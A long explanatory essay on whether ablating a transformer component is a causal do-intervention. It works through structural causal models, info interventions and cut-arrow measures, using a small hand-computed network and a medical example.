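# Does removing a neural network component's output count as a causal intervention?

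## Causal models, the do-operator and the transformer as a causal graph

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. One of its most common experiments is ablation, in which a researcher replaces one part's output with a value meant to represent that part's absence, runs the network, and compares the result with an ordinary run. Researchers often describe ablation in terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with causes rather than correlations. They call the ablation an "intervention" and say that the part "causes" whatever changes. These terms have exact definitions in causal inference, but "removal" can refer to several different edits of a network.

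GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. After a lone "N", it gives some probability to common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an example from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), it is far more confident of "athan". The usual explanation involves an induction head, which is a kind of attention head, a unit that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. This head picks out the token that followed the earlier "N" and raises its score. Suppose, as is typical, a researcher deletes the head's output, finds that "athan" is no longer the most likely token, and reports that the head causes the model to complete the name.

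Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did something close to this in a small two-layer transformer. They fed an unrelated text to every path that runs through two induction heads, while the rest of the network processed the original text. The loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token, moved up or down by an average of 0.702 per token. To make a causal claim from such a number, a researcher has to say what she changed, what she left alone, and whether another way of deleting the output would have changed the same things.

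### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The standard framework for describing causal interventions is the structural causal model, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1990s. It consists of variables and equations, called mechanisms, each of which computes one variable from others. The variables in X's equation are the parents of X, and X is their child. Drawing an arrow from each parent to each of its children gives the causal graph. Some variables, called exogenous, represent background conditions that the modeller leaves unexplained, so they have no equations. Their values determine the values of all the other variables.

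The equals sign in such a model is an assignment. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, where y = βx + u and u collects every other influence on the symptom. The equation can be solved for x, but the result would suggest that the symptom causes the disease. The arrow from disease to symptom shows the direction of the computation. The framework also assumes what Pearl calls autonomy, which means that each mechanism stays the same when someone alters another. Without this assumption, there would be little point in asking what happens when a single equation changes.

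The do-operator makes exactly that kind of change. Writing do(X = x) means deleting the mechanism of X, putting the constant x in its place, and keeping every other mechanism. Gong and Zhu, in *Info Intervention*, work through a three-variable case:

- Z = f
- T = g(Z, background factors)
- Y = h(T, Z)

Here Z is how ill a patient is, T is whether she gets a treatment, and Y is whether she recovers. The graph has the arrows Z → T, Z → Y and T → Y. Under do(T = 1), the second line becomes T = 1. The arrow Z → T disappears because the equation for T no longer contains Z. The arrows T → Y and Z → Y stay because the equation for Y still has T and Z as inputs. So the operation cuts the arrows into the variable being set and keeps the arrows out of it.

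*Parasite Features* (2026) describes an intervention on a network as replacing one value and "leaving everything else untouched", a phrase that can be misread. The other mechanisms stay the same, but their outputs may change because the network continues its run from the replaced value. The purpose of the experiment is to see which outputs change.

### Intervening and conditioning

Probabilities enter through the background factors. When the graph has no cycles and the background factors are independent of one another, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. For the medical example:

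P(z, t, y) = P(z) · P(t | z) · P(y | t, z)

An intervention on T strikes out T's own factor and fixes t wherever it occurs in the others:

P(z, y | do(T = t)) = P(z) · P(y | t, z)

The general rule, which Pearl calls the truncated factorisation, has the same form for any number of variables: drop the factors of the variables that somebody has set, and keep the rest. Summing over z gives the distribution of the outcome alone:

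P(y | do(T = t)) = Σ P(z) · P(y | t, z)

The conditional probability P(y | T = t) describes the patients who happened to get treatment t, who may be sicker than average. It weights the same terms by P(z | t) instead of P(z), the weight used for the intervention.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe cases recover with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.3 if not; mild cases recover with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.7 if not. Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and treating no one gives 0.50. But in the records, treated patients recover at a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 and untreated patients at 0.62, even though treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.2 in both groups.

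The two calculations differ because Z influences both the treatment and the recovery. They agree when there is no such common cause, as Pearl proves for the chain Z → X → Y, in which Z affects Y only through X.

### The transformer as a causal model

A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most current language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position in the text. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made "residual stream" the common name for this vector as it passes through the layers. The stream starts as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then adds to it the outputs of several attention heads and of an MLP layer, a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. Attention heads also take in the streams at earlier positions, and only they move information between positions. In the notation of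 McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, with a for the attention output of layer l and m for its MLP output:

z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

The final stream is therefore a plain sum: the token's encoding plus everything that any component has added at that position.

The last step turns this sum into logits, the scores from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. The model that McGrath and colleagues study, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, first divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies the result by fixed matrices. Because the divisor depends on the whole stream, the components' contributions add up to the logits only if we hold the divisor constant. Suppose one component has added (6, 0) to a two-number stream and another has added (0, 8). The root mean square of (6, 8) is about 7.07,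 so the 6 becomes 0.85. Removing the second component's term lowers the root mean square to 4.24, and the 6 becomes 1.41, even though the first component's output hasn't changed.

All of this fits the definition of a structural causal model, and McGrath and colleagues explicitly treat the graph of the computation as the causal graph. The prompt supplies the exogenous variables. Every internal value and every logit is a variable whose mechanism is the part of the network that computes it. McGrath and colleagues add that this describes the network's own arithmetic, and that they do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

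Causal inference is easier in a neural network than in most settings. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* explains that scientists usually have data but no access to the underlying mechanisms, and that observational data almost always leave the effects of interventions undetermined. With a neural network, the researcher has access to every mechanism down to the last parameter, can read every value, and can run as many interventions as she likes. The mechanisms are also autonomous, since overwriting one component's output doesn't change the weights of the others.

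A researcher still has to choose the variables. *Parasite Features* treats each neuron in a layer as a node, while McGrath and colleagues use whole layers and concede that this is probably too coarse. Much work on circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a particular behaviour, uses attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and note that a neuron-level graph can have more than a billion edges even for a relatively small language model.

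The difference between conditioning and intervening also applies to transformers. A researcher could condition on the induction head's output by collecting the prompts on which it is close to zero and observing how GPT-2 behaves on them. Most of these prompts would presumably contain no repetition, so every other component would receive different input too. The prompt is a common cause of the head's output and the answer, as the severity of the illness was in the medical example.

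### A network small enough to compute by hand

The rest of the discussion uses a network with one input, two components and one output, and a residual stream that is a single number:

- x = 2
- A = 3x
- B = −0.5(x + A)
- Y = x + A + B

Here x is the encoded token, A is the output of an early component, and B is the output of a later component, which multiplies the stream it receives, x + A, by −0.5. Y is the final stream, which is also the model's output because the example has no normalisation. In the ordinary run, x = 2 and A = 6, so B = −0.5 × 8 = −4 and Y = 2 + 6 − 4 = 4.

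Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain their method with a two-layer residual network that has the same arrangement. Its output is f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x, so f0 corresponds to A and f1 to B.

The example also shows why observing A = 0 differs from setting A to 0, even in a network with no randomness. In ordinary runs, A is 0 only when x = 0, and B and Y are then 0 too. Setting A to 0 while x stays at 2 creates a combination that no ordinary run contains.

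A transformer's causal graph can take two forms. The layered graph has a separate variable, r1 = x + A, for the residual stream after a component's output A is added to its previous value x. The unrolled graph eliminates r1 by substituting x + A wherever it occurs.

| Variable | Value | Mechanism in the layered graph | Mechanism in the unrolled graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3x (arrow from x) | 3x (arrow from x) |
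| r1 | 8 | x + A (arrows from x and A) | absent |
| B | −4 | −0.5 · r1 (arrow from r1) | −0.5(x + A) (arrows from x and A) |
| Y | 4 | r1 + B (arrows from r1 and B) | x + A + B (arrows from x, A and B) |

In the layered graph, A has one child, r1, which feeds everything later. In the unrolled graph, A has two children, B and Y. Both graphs compute the same function, Y = 2x.

Real transformers can be drawn in the same two ways. The layered graph is closer to how the software runs, with a stream that each component reads from and adds to. It has a bottleneck after every addition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) relies on this in looking for a state that separates a network's input from its output. According to the paper, that state has to come after the addition in a network with residual connections, and in a transformer it consists of the streams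 at all token positions together.

Work on circuits usually uses the unrolled drawing. Since the stream is a sum, any component can receive what any earlier component added, even many layers before, so the graph needs an arrow for every such pair. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 arrows in such a graph for GPT-2. Of these, 28,512 run from one attention head to another, partly because a head has three separate inputs (its query, key and value), and 157 run into the output: one from each of the 144 heads, one from each of the 12 MLP layers and one from the encoded input. Tan and colleagues point out that circuit methods count normalisation inside the network as part of the component that receives the stream, which keeps the graph exact.

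Unrolling writes any state of the stream as the sum of the outputs of earlier components. This doesn't imply that the output is a sum of independent contributions, one for each path from input to output. The small network's output is such a sum because B is linear, and its four paths contribute 2, 6, −1 and −3, which add up to 4. A commenter on *The Residual Expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in real transformers, whose heads and MLP layers are nonlinear, the output need not be a sum over separate paths.

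A researcher who reports removing A from this network may have done any of three things. She may have set A to a value, replacing the equation A = 3x with a constant and running the rest of the network from there. She may have cut the information flowing out of A, so that A still computes 6 but its children receive some other number, which Gong and Zhu call an info intervention. Or she may have dropped A's term from a sum, removing it from the stream for every later component or for only one of them.

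## The view that zeroing a component's output is a do-intervention

Many interpretability researchers treat removal as an ordinary causal intervention. They reason that a neural network is a causal model whose equations they can read, and zero is a constant, so running the network with a component's output A set to zero is do(A = 0). *Look Before You Leap* (2023), a study of how language models solve retrieval tasks, traces this way of treating networks to papers by Vig and colleagues in 2020 and by Geiger and colleagues in 2021. It describes causal interventions as experiments that "replace a set of activations with fixed values", where an activation is any value the network computes between input and output.

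### The argument from the computation graph

McGrath and colleagues begin by treating a transformer as a structural causal model. The prompt is exogenous, and the values that the network computes are endogenous, meaning that equations determine them. The endogenous variables are the residual stream after each layer, the output of each attention layer and MLP layer, and the logits, with separate variables for each token position. Their definition of a structural causal model also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which here comes from the prompts the researcher samples.

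The graph has no cycles because layers run in order. Attention in a language model uses only the current and earlier positions, so an activation at a later token can't be a parent of one at an earlier token. Networks that draw random numbers while they run, such as diffusion models, also fit the scheme if the graph includes an extra exogenous variable for each source of noise.

Zeroing a component's output then counts as an intervention by the definition of the do-operator. To carry out do(Z = z′) on a transformer, a researcher attaches a hook, a short piece of code that overwrites one value partway through a run. McGrath and colleagues call this identical to intervening in a structural causal model, which is hard to dispute as a claim about the arithmetic. The hook replaces the value the component computed from its inputs with a constant and leaves every later function unchanged. Zero is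 one of four replacements they list; the others are an average over prompts, the value on a noisy copy of the prompt, and the value on a different prompt. Which of them best represents a component's absence is a separate question.

They also show that an ablation study measures a total effect. The total effect of changing Z from z to z′ is the output under do(Z = z′) minus the output under do(Z = z), with everything after Z free to respond. If z is the value Z already has, do(Z = z) changes nothing, so the total effect is the ablated output minus the ordinary output, which is what an ablation study reports. In the small network, do(A = 6) returns the ordinary Y = 4 and do(A = 0) returns Y = 1, so the total effect of zeroing A is −3.

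*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) restates this view for a network of three equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the only exogenous variable. Setting one neuron to zero is a hard intervention on one coordinate of H₂, meaning that it replaces that coordinate's mechanism with a constant. The input and the intervention together determine every value in the network. Probability enters only when the researcher samples inputs or interventions, so a claim like "ablating this neuron lowers the score by 0.2" is usually about an average over the samples the researcher chose.

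### Dropping a term and setting it to zero

Researchers often describe removal as taking a term out of a sum. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do this in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a recurrent architecture where, as in a transformer, every layer adds to a residual stream. They "removed" a layer by setting the value it adds to zero, then measured how well the model still completed sentences such as "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", where the right answer is the third friend named earlier. Removing layer 0 or layer 39, out of 48 layers, hurt performance most. When they removed layers one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least, they could remove about half with little effect on accuracy.

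Deleting a component's output A gives the same run as do(A = 0), although the first shortens an equation and the second changes a value, as long as A is deleted from every sum in which it occurs. The first later component that takes the residual stream as input then receives the same total as it would under do(A = 0), because adding zero changes nothing, so it computes the same output. The same argument applies to each component after that and to the final conversion to logits.

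In the small network, do(A = 0) gives r1 = 2 + 0 = 2, then B = −0.5 × 2 = −1, then Y = 2 − 1 = 1. Deleting A's term instead leaves B = −0.5x and Y = x + B, which again come to −1 and 1. Only A can differ. It is 0 under do(A = 0), but after the deletion the equation A = 3x may still run and produce a 6 that no later variable uses. Measuring later variables therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

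With normalisation, the equivalence holds only if each reader recomputes its divisor from the shortened sum. If a researcher removes the 8 from the earlier stream (6, 8) but keeps the old divisor, the 6 becomes 0.85 instead of 1.41. That is a valid experiment, but it sets both the component's output and the divisor, so it isn't do(A = 0).

So the case for calling removal a do-intervention on A depends on three conditions:

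1. A is a variable of the graph.
2. The replacement value doesn't depend on the input.
3. Every reader of A receives the replacement.

Violations of condition 2 are easy to miss because they don't show up in a single run. Suppose a researcher replaces A with −x. On the prompt x = 2, this gives the same run as do(A = −2). On x = 3 the replacement is −3, so across prompts she has replaced one function of the input with another. In noise ablation, in the form McGrath and colleagues list, the replacement also depends on the prompt, since it is the component's value on a noisy copy of the same prompt. In both cases, each run is a do-intervention with its own constant, but no single do(A = a) describes the whole experiment.

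If condition 3 fails, even a single run can produce values that no do-intervention on A could produce. Suppose B receives 0 in place of A while Y still receives 6. Then B = −1 and Y = 2 + 6 − 1 = 7. Setting A to a constant a gives B = −1 only if a = 0, but then Y = 1, so no constant gives both B = −1 and Y = 7.

### Zeroing the component and zeroing the stream

The layered graph contains a second variable that a researcher could set to zero, the stream r1 = x + A. Setting it is also a hard intervention, with a different result:

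| Run | x | A | r1 | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 6 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| do(A = 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| do(r1 = 0) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under do(r1 = 0), the later part of the network loses x as well as A, and the total effect is −4 instead of −3. The unrolled graph has no variable r1, so the same edit there means removing x and A from the inputs to both B and Y. The difference is much larger in a transformer, where zeroing the stream after the tenth layer erases the encoding of the token at that position and everything that ten layers have added to it. A large drop in performance is therefore very little evidence about the tenth layer.

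"We zeroed layer 10" can mean zeroing either the layer's output or the residual stream state at that layer. McGrath and colleagues treat both layer outputs and stream states as endogenous variables, so both edits are do-interventions in their model, and only the notation distinguishes them. The two edits can also be confused in code. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out that the hook on a layer's input in their library gives access to the residual stream itself, so overwriting the value there also changes what all later layers receive. To alter the input of only one layer, they copy the value first.

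### Ablation as a three-variable model

Classifying zeroing A as do(A = 0) leaves open what anyone learns from the edit. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that scientists normally intervene to test a causal model they don't know. In a neural network, intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which just reproduces the architecture. In the small network, for example, do(A = 0) changes B and Y, as anyone could have predicted from the equations.

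Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, accept the premise. They write that researchers already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but lack a simpler description that a person can understand. The theory of causal abstraction gives conditions under which a small causal model correctly simplifies a large one. Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the small model's terms should give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the small model.

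Geiger and colleagues treat ablation as a special case and compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience, which use damage to a brain region as a clue to its function. The small model has an input X, an output Y, and a binary variable Z that is 0 when the component is intact and 1 when the researcher has ablated it. The arrows are X → Y and Z → Y. Y is the full network's output if Z = 0 and the degraded behaviour the researcher predicts if Z = 1.

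For the small network with A as the target, the model is:

- Y = 2x if Z = 0
- Y = 0.5x if Z = 1

Two maps connect the three-variable model to the network. The first translates interventions, leaving an edit of the input unchanged and turning the ablation of A into do(Z = 1). The second translates states. It copies the input and the output, and sets Z to 0 if A has the value the input would ordinarily give it, here 3x, and to 1 otherwise. When x = 2, ablating A in the network gives A = 0 and Y = 1. Since A would ordinarily be 6, this state translates to X = 2, Z = 1, Y = 1. Setting Z = 1 in the three-variable model with X = 2 also gives Y = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the two states are the same.

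They disagree at x = 0, but only on Z. A is also 0 in the ordinary run on that input, so the state map classifies the component as intact even after an ablation. Strictly, the definition holds only for inputs where the ablation changes the component's value. This restriction is unlikely to matter for an attention head, whose output is a list of hundreds of numbers that will almost never all be zero.

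More importantly in practice, the researcher has to write down the degraded behaviour, which makes a prediction that the experiment can refute. Geiger and colleagues give the example of erasing the concept "dog" from a captioning model. The prediction is that the model will caption pictures of dogs inaccurately and everything else as before. If it also starts to caption cats inaccurately, the three-variable model is false, even though the ablation did hurt performance on dogs.

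This account supports the view that zeroing is a do-intervention only at the level of the small model, where ablation is do(Z = 1). Geiger and colleagues also map other edits to Z = 1, including projecting the activations onto a subspace, which removes only part of the component's value and leaves the rest dependent on the input. Since Z = 1 does not distinguish between kinds of ablation, the evidence that zeroing is a hard intervention on the network still comes from the network's own equations, as in McGrath and colleagues' argument.

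The three-variable model also has no variable for the concept and the values it could take. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept but don't characterise how. In the small network, Z separates 2x from 0.5x, but the three-variable model doesn't show that A computes 3x or that B responds to A with the opposite sign.

### Determinism and the faithfulness objection

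*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online post about choosing between candidate circuits, raises an objection that would undercut all of this if it were right. The post argues that "no faithful DAG exists over network activations" because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is the kind of causal graph used here. The post takes the point from *Factored space models* (2024), which proposes an alternative to causal graphs and lists computer programs among the systems whose deterministic relationships cause problems for such graphs.

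A causal graph implies that certain variables will be statistically independent once the values of certain others are known, and d-separation is the rule for reading these independences off the arrows. A probability distribution satisfies the Markov condition if it contains every independence the graph implies. It is faithful to the graph if it contains no other independences.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows that determinism can create independences that the causal graph does not imply. Take the graph X → Y → Z with Y = f(X). Once X is known, Y is known too, so Y and Z are independent given X. The graph does not imply this independence, because it contains an arrow from Y to Z. The PC algorithm, a standard procedure that recovers a graph from independence tests, would delete that arrow. It would also delete any link between X and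 Z, leaving Z with no causes.

The small network fails in the same way. Once x is known, A, B and Y are all fixed, so A is trivially independent of Y given x. A procedure that relied on conditional independence tests would drop the arrow A → Y, even though A appears in the equation for Y.

The usual defence of faithfulness, that violations need a coincidence, doesn't apply to a neural network, because its activations are deterministic by construction on every prompt. The objection is therefore correct about the statistics. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), by contrast, two causal paths from one variable to another cancel because the product of two coefficients happens to be exactly −1, and researchers often argue that such exact values are negligibly rare.

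But the do-operator doesn't use the statistics. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* introduces faithfulness for designing algorithms that infer a graph from a distribution or a dataset, and a researcher studying a transformer already has the graph. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model without probability. In their definition, one variable is a parent of another if changing it, with all the rest held fixed, changes the other's computed value in at least one setting. A is a parent of Y because, with x = 2 and B = −4 held fixed, changing A from 6 to 0 changes Y from 4 to −2. It doesn't matter that no prompt would ever produce this combination.

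The reply also holds in a harder case. Suppose the researcher had only a record of ordinary runs and wanted the effect of do(A = 0) at x = 2. To use Pearl's truncated factorisation, she would need the distribution of B given x = 2 and A = 0. That distribution is undefined, because A is always 6 when x is 2. With the equations, she can compute B = −1 directly. So the do-operator is usable on a deterministic system because the researcher has access to its mechanisms.

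The objection still applies to other uses of causal graphs. Anyone who tries to infer which components influence which from a table of recorded activations will run into the false independences that *Causal discovery for time series* describes. The coincidence in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* can also mislead people who intervene. If B were −(x + A) instead of −0.5(x + A), Y would be 0 for every value of A. do(A = 0) would correctly give a total effect of zero, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that A has no influence on Y, because A affects Y along two paths that cancel. Inferring "no connection" from "no effect" assumes that nothing cancels, which is closely related to assuming faithfulness.

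### The analyst's choice of variables

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* also objects that a structural causal model requires its user to pick the variables first, while in a large language model the meaningful causal units are unknown and distributed. This objection is harder to answer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) analyses the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model using attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and suggests that later work should use single neurons or groups of neurons. McGrath and colleagues ablate whole layers, and Asiaee's example of a hard intervention concerns one neuron. The same network can be used to justify any of these choices.

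Whether an edit counts as do() depends on which variables the graph contains. Suppose that A in the small network is the combined output of two heads, A₁ = x and A₂ = 2x, and a researcher zeroes A₁. In a graph with a node for each head, this is do(A₁ = 0), a hard intervention. In a graph where the only node is A, the edit changes the equation A = 3x into A = 2x, which still depends on the input, so it is not a hard intervention on A. The values in the run are the same under both graphs, with A = 4, B = −3 and Y = 3. Whether Condition 1 holds therefore depends on the graph as well as the experiment, and the claim "we intervened on A" is incomplete unless the paper lists its variables.

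Geiger and colleagues see the freedom to choose variables as an advantage. Single neurons often help represent several unrelated concepts, so a theory restricted to neurons would fail. They want a framework that lets the analyst choose neurons, directions in activation space or whole components, and they regard the usefulness of any particular choice as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can falsify. *Factored space models* goes further and aims to treat functions of variables as no less basic than the variables themselves, so that r1 would be as basic as x and A.

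This view is a good answer to the worry that the word "intervention" is empty, because once someone has chosen the variables, it is a matter of fact whether an edit replaces one of their mechanisms with a constant. The view helps less with interpreting results. If an experimenter zeroes a head that does two unrelated jobs, she will correctly measure the total effect of losing both, but she can't tell from that number that the head had two jobs.

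## The view that removal cuts outgoing information and leaves the component alone

When a researcher zeroes an attention head, the head normally still runs. It computes its output, and a hook replaces that output with zeros before the network adds it to the residual stream. The notation do(A = 0) represents this as removing the head's mechanism, although the hook doesn't change that mechanism. Another operation in causal inference matches the software more closely because it leaves the component alone and changes only what later variables receive.

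### The info intervention

Gong and Zhu devised this operation, the info intervention, for variables that nobody can set, such as age. It is hard to say what do(Age = 32) would mean for a 22-year-old, but someone could falsely tell an employer that she is 32, and we can ask what she would then earn. Gong and Zhu write σ(X = x̃) for sending the value x̃ to X's children. The operation keeps every mechanism in the model, including X's own, and replaces X with x̃ in each child's equation. Variables further downstream then respond as usual.

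In the medical model, do(T = 1) put a constant in place of the equation for the treatment T. By contrast, σ(T = 1) keeps that equation and changes the one for recovery, from Y = h(T, Z) to Y = h(1, Z), where Z is the illness. The info intervention therefore cuts the arrow out of T, and the do-operator cuts the arrow into it. The small network shows the same difference when its later variables receive 0 in place of A:

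| | Ordinary run | do(A = 0) | σ(A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation for A | 3x | 0 | 3x |
| Equation for B | −0.5(x + A) | −0.5(x + A) | −0.5(x + 0) |
| Equation for Y | x + A + B | x + A + B | x + 0 + B |
| Arrow into A | present | absent | present |
| Arrows out of A | present | present | absent |
| Values of A, B and Y | 6, −4, 4 | 0, −1, 1 | 6, −1, 1 |

Both operations give the same values for B and Y, and only A differs. After a zeroing hook, A is 6 if the letter stands for the number the component computes, and 0 if it stands for the number that leaves the hook.

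This agreement is general. For the medical model, the distribution after an info intervention keeps all three factors:

P(z, t, y | σ(T = t̃)) = P(z) · P(t | z) · P(y | t̃, z)

Here t is the treatment the doctors chose and t̃ is the treatment that acts on the patient's body. Summing over t removes the middle factor, because the probabilities of the doctors' choices add to 1. The remaining product, P(z) · P(y | t̃, z), is the distribution under do(T = t̃). Gong and Zhu show that the same holds for any set of variables that excludes the one intervened on. A dispute about which of the two operations a researcher performed is therefore about how to describe A.

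### What the actual value is good for

The description still matters for some questions. With the invented numbers from the medical example, treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.70. Under do(T = 1), every patient in the model has T = 1, so this rate can't be broken down by treatment group. Under σ(T = 1), the model keeps the doctors' actual choices, so the rate can be calculated separately for the patients they would have treated and those they would not. Of the patients the doctors would have left untreated, 20% are severely ill, and their recovery rate if treated is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The patients the doctors chose to treat are mostly severe cases, and their rate is 0.58.

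The network equivalent is to ask how much a component matters on inputs where its output was naturally large. Suppose there are four inputs, x = 0, 1, 2 and 5, for which A is 0, 3, 6 and 15. Sending 0 in place of A lowers Y from 2x to 0.5x, a drop of 0, 1.5, 3 and 7.5, or 3 on average. On the two inputs where A is at least 6, the average drop is 5.25. This second average is useful for an induction head, which may contribute almost nothing on most texts and a great deal on texts with repetition. Under do(A = 0), no input has A ≥ 6, so there are no inputs to average over.

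The advantage is modest, because someone who thinks in terms of do(A = 0) can look up A in an ordinary run and get the same 5.25, though this means combining values from two models. The complaint about age, which was Gong and Zhu's main motive, has little force here because a researcher can set any activation to any number.

Keeping the mechanisms also helps when she removes two components. Under do(A = 0, B = 0), both are 0 and Y is 2. If she instead sends 0 in place of both outputs, Y is also 2, but B's own equation still runs on the input it received and gives −1. She can therefore see that losing A would have moved B from −4 to −1, even though the network never used that −1.

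In 2013, Thomas Richardson and James Robins had already proposed the single-world intervention graph, which shows both values of an intervened variable at once. It splits the variable into a random node, which keeps only the incoming arrows, and a fixed node, which holds the chosen value and has only outgoing arrows. For the small network, a node with the value 6 would receive the arrow from x, and a separate node with the value 0 would send arrows to B and Y. Gong and Zhu leave out the fixed node and consider the result neater. They also say that their framework derives the distribution after the intervention, whereas Richardson and Robins assume it. That difference has no practical consequence for a network with known equations.

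Both drawings show that, among equally ill patients, the recovery that treatment would bring is independent of the treatment the doctors actually chose, because no arrow runs from T to Y any longer. Statisticians call this ignorability, and it justifies comparing treated and untreated patients of the same severity.

### A cut arrow still needs a value

"Cutting the information" that A sends to B sounds like pure deletion, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement value. The equation B = −0.5(x + A) needs two inputs, so it has no result without a value in place of A. In an info intervention, the constant x̃ is that value.

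Dropping a term from a sum seems to avoid choosing a replacement value only because adding zero changes nothing. If B were x · A, deleting A from the equation would leave B = x, the same result as replacing A with 1, whereas replacing A with 0 would give B = 0. "Remove A" could then mean either operation, and the word "remove" would give no reason to prefer one.

Even in a sum, the effect of dropping a term depends on how the sum is written. Let A* = 3x − 6, so that A = 6 + A*, and let the network add the 6 to the stream as a separate constant. The network still computes the same Y for every x, but dropping A* leaves the later variables with 6 in place of A. At x = 2, where A* is 0, this changes nothing, although dropping the original term lowered Y from 4 to 1. So dropping a term always gives the later variables some value.

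Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, make the need for a value explicit. They want to measure the strength of an arrow by the damage that cutting it does, and they think of each arrow as a wire that connects the output of one device to the input of another. Once somebody has cut the wire from X to Y, the open end at Y needs an input. Their rule is to feed it random values with the same distribution as X. If Z is Y's other parent, the result is:

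P_cut(y | z) = Σ P(x′) · P(y | x′, z), summed over x′

They justify P(x′) on the grounds that a saboteur who sees only the wire knows how often X takes each value but doesn't know Z. In their example, older people request a vaccine more often, and the vaccine fails more often in older people. Cutting the arrow from the request to the infection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or who requested one. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy, in bits, between the ordinary distribution and the distribution after the cut. They stress that this is an intervention on an arrow, unlike Pearl's interventions, which set variables.

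They also give a procedure for a table of observations, in which one shuffles the column for X and recomputes Y in each row from the shuffled value and the row's other inputs. This is very nearly resample ablation for one reader, in which the reader processes one prompt but receives a component's output from another.

### Feeding several open ends

With several cut wires, there is a further choice. Janzing and colleagues feed each open end an independent draw. They contrast this with an earlier rule by Ay and Krakauer from 2007, which draws the values for all the open ends together, from their joint distribution. (A better-known measure by Ay and Polani from 2008 doesn't cut arrows at all and uses the do-operator.)

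The difference is clearest in an example with three bits. Let Y be a fair coin flip, let X be a copy of Y, and let Z = X XOR Y, which is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they match. Since X always equals Y, Z is always 0. Suppose we then cut both arrows into Z.

- With joint feeding, the open ends receive 0 and 0 half the time and 1 and 1 the other half. The inputs still match, so Z is still always 0.
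- With independent feeding, all four pairs of inputs are equally likely. The inputs differ in two of them, so Z becomes a fair coin.

Under the joint rule, cutting both arrows has no effect. But cutting only the arrow from X to Z gives Z one random input and one real one, which makes Z a fair coin and gives the arrow a strength of 1 bit. The same is true of the arrow from Y. Janzing and colleagues find it unacceptable that each arrow would matter while the pair did not, and one of their postulates for a measure of causal strength is that a set of arrows with zero strength has no subset with a strength above zero. When the inputs are fed independently, the pair has a strength of 1 bit.

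A second argument against the joint rule uses the chain X → Y → Z, where each variable copies the one before it. Suppose a researcher cuts both arrows. Under joint feeding, the open ends at Y and Z always receive matching values, so Y and Z always agree, even though the graph no longer contains an arrow that could explain the agreement.

A researcher who resamples several heads at once must also choose between taking all the replacements from one donor prompt, which is joint feeding, and using a separate donor for each head. Suppose two heads each output 1 if the text is French and 0 if it isn't, and a later component reacts only when the two outputs differ. If both replacements come from one donor, they always match, so the later component never reacts and the researcher may conclude that it doesn't depend on the heads. If each head has its own donor, and half of the donors are French, the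 outputs differ half the time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used joint feeding in their experiment, with one unrelated text for both induction heads.

Feeding cut arrows jointly can do more damage than feeding them independently. Janzing and colleagues describe a code in which several bits copy one source bit and a decoder outputs the majority value. With three copies, cutting one arrow into the decoder doesn't change the output, because the other two copies still form a majority. If a researcher cuts two arrows and feeds them independently, the decoder is wrong only when both random bits are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. If she feeds them jointly, the two bits always agree, so both are wrong half the time.

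Whether to use one donor prompt for all the heads or a separate donor for each depends on the purpose of the test. A single donor preserves the agreement between the heads, so it tests whether the later component depends on the information they carry about the original prompt. Separate donors also destroy the agreement, which exposes components that depend on it. But they produce combinations that no prompt would, such as one head signalling French and the other not, and a large effect may partly be a response to those combinations. A report on several resampled heads should therefore state how many donors it used.

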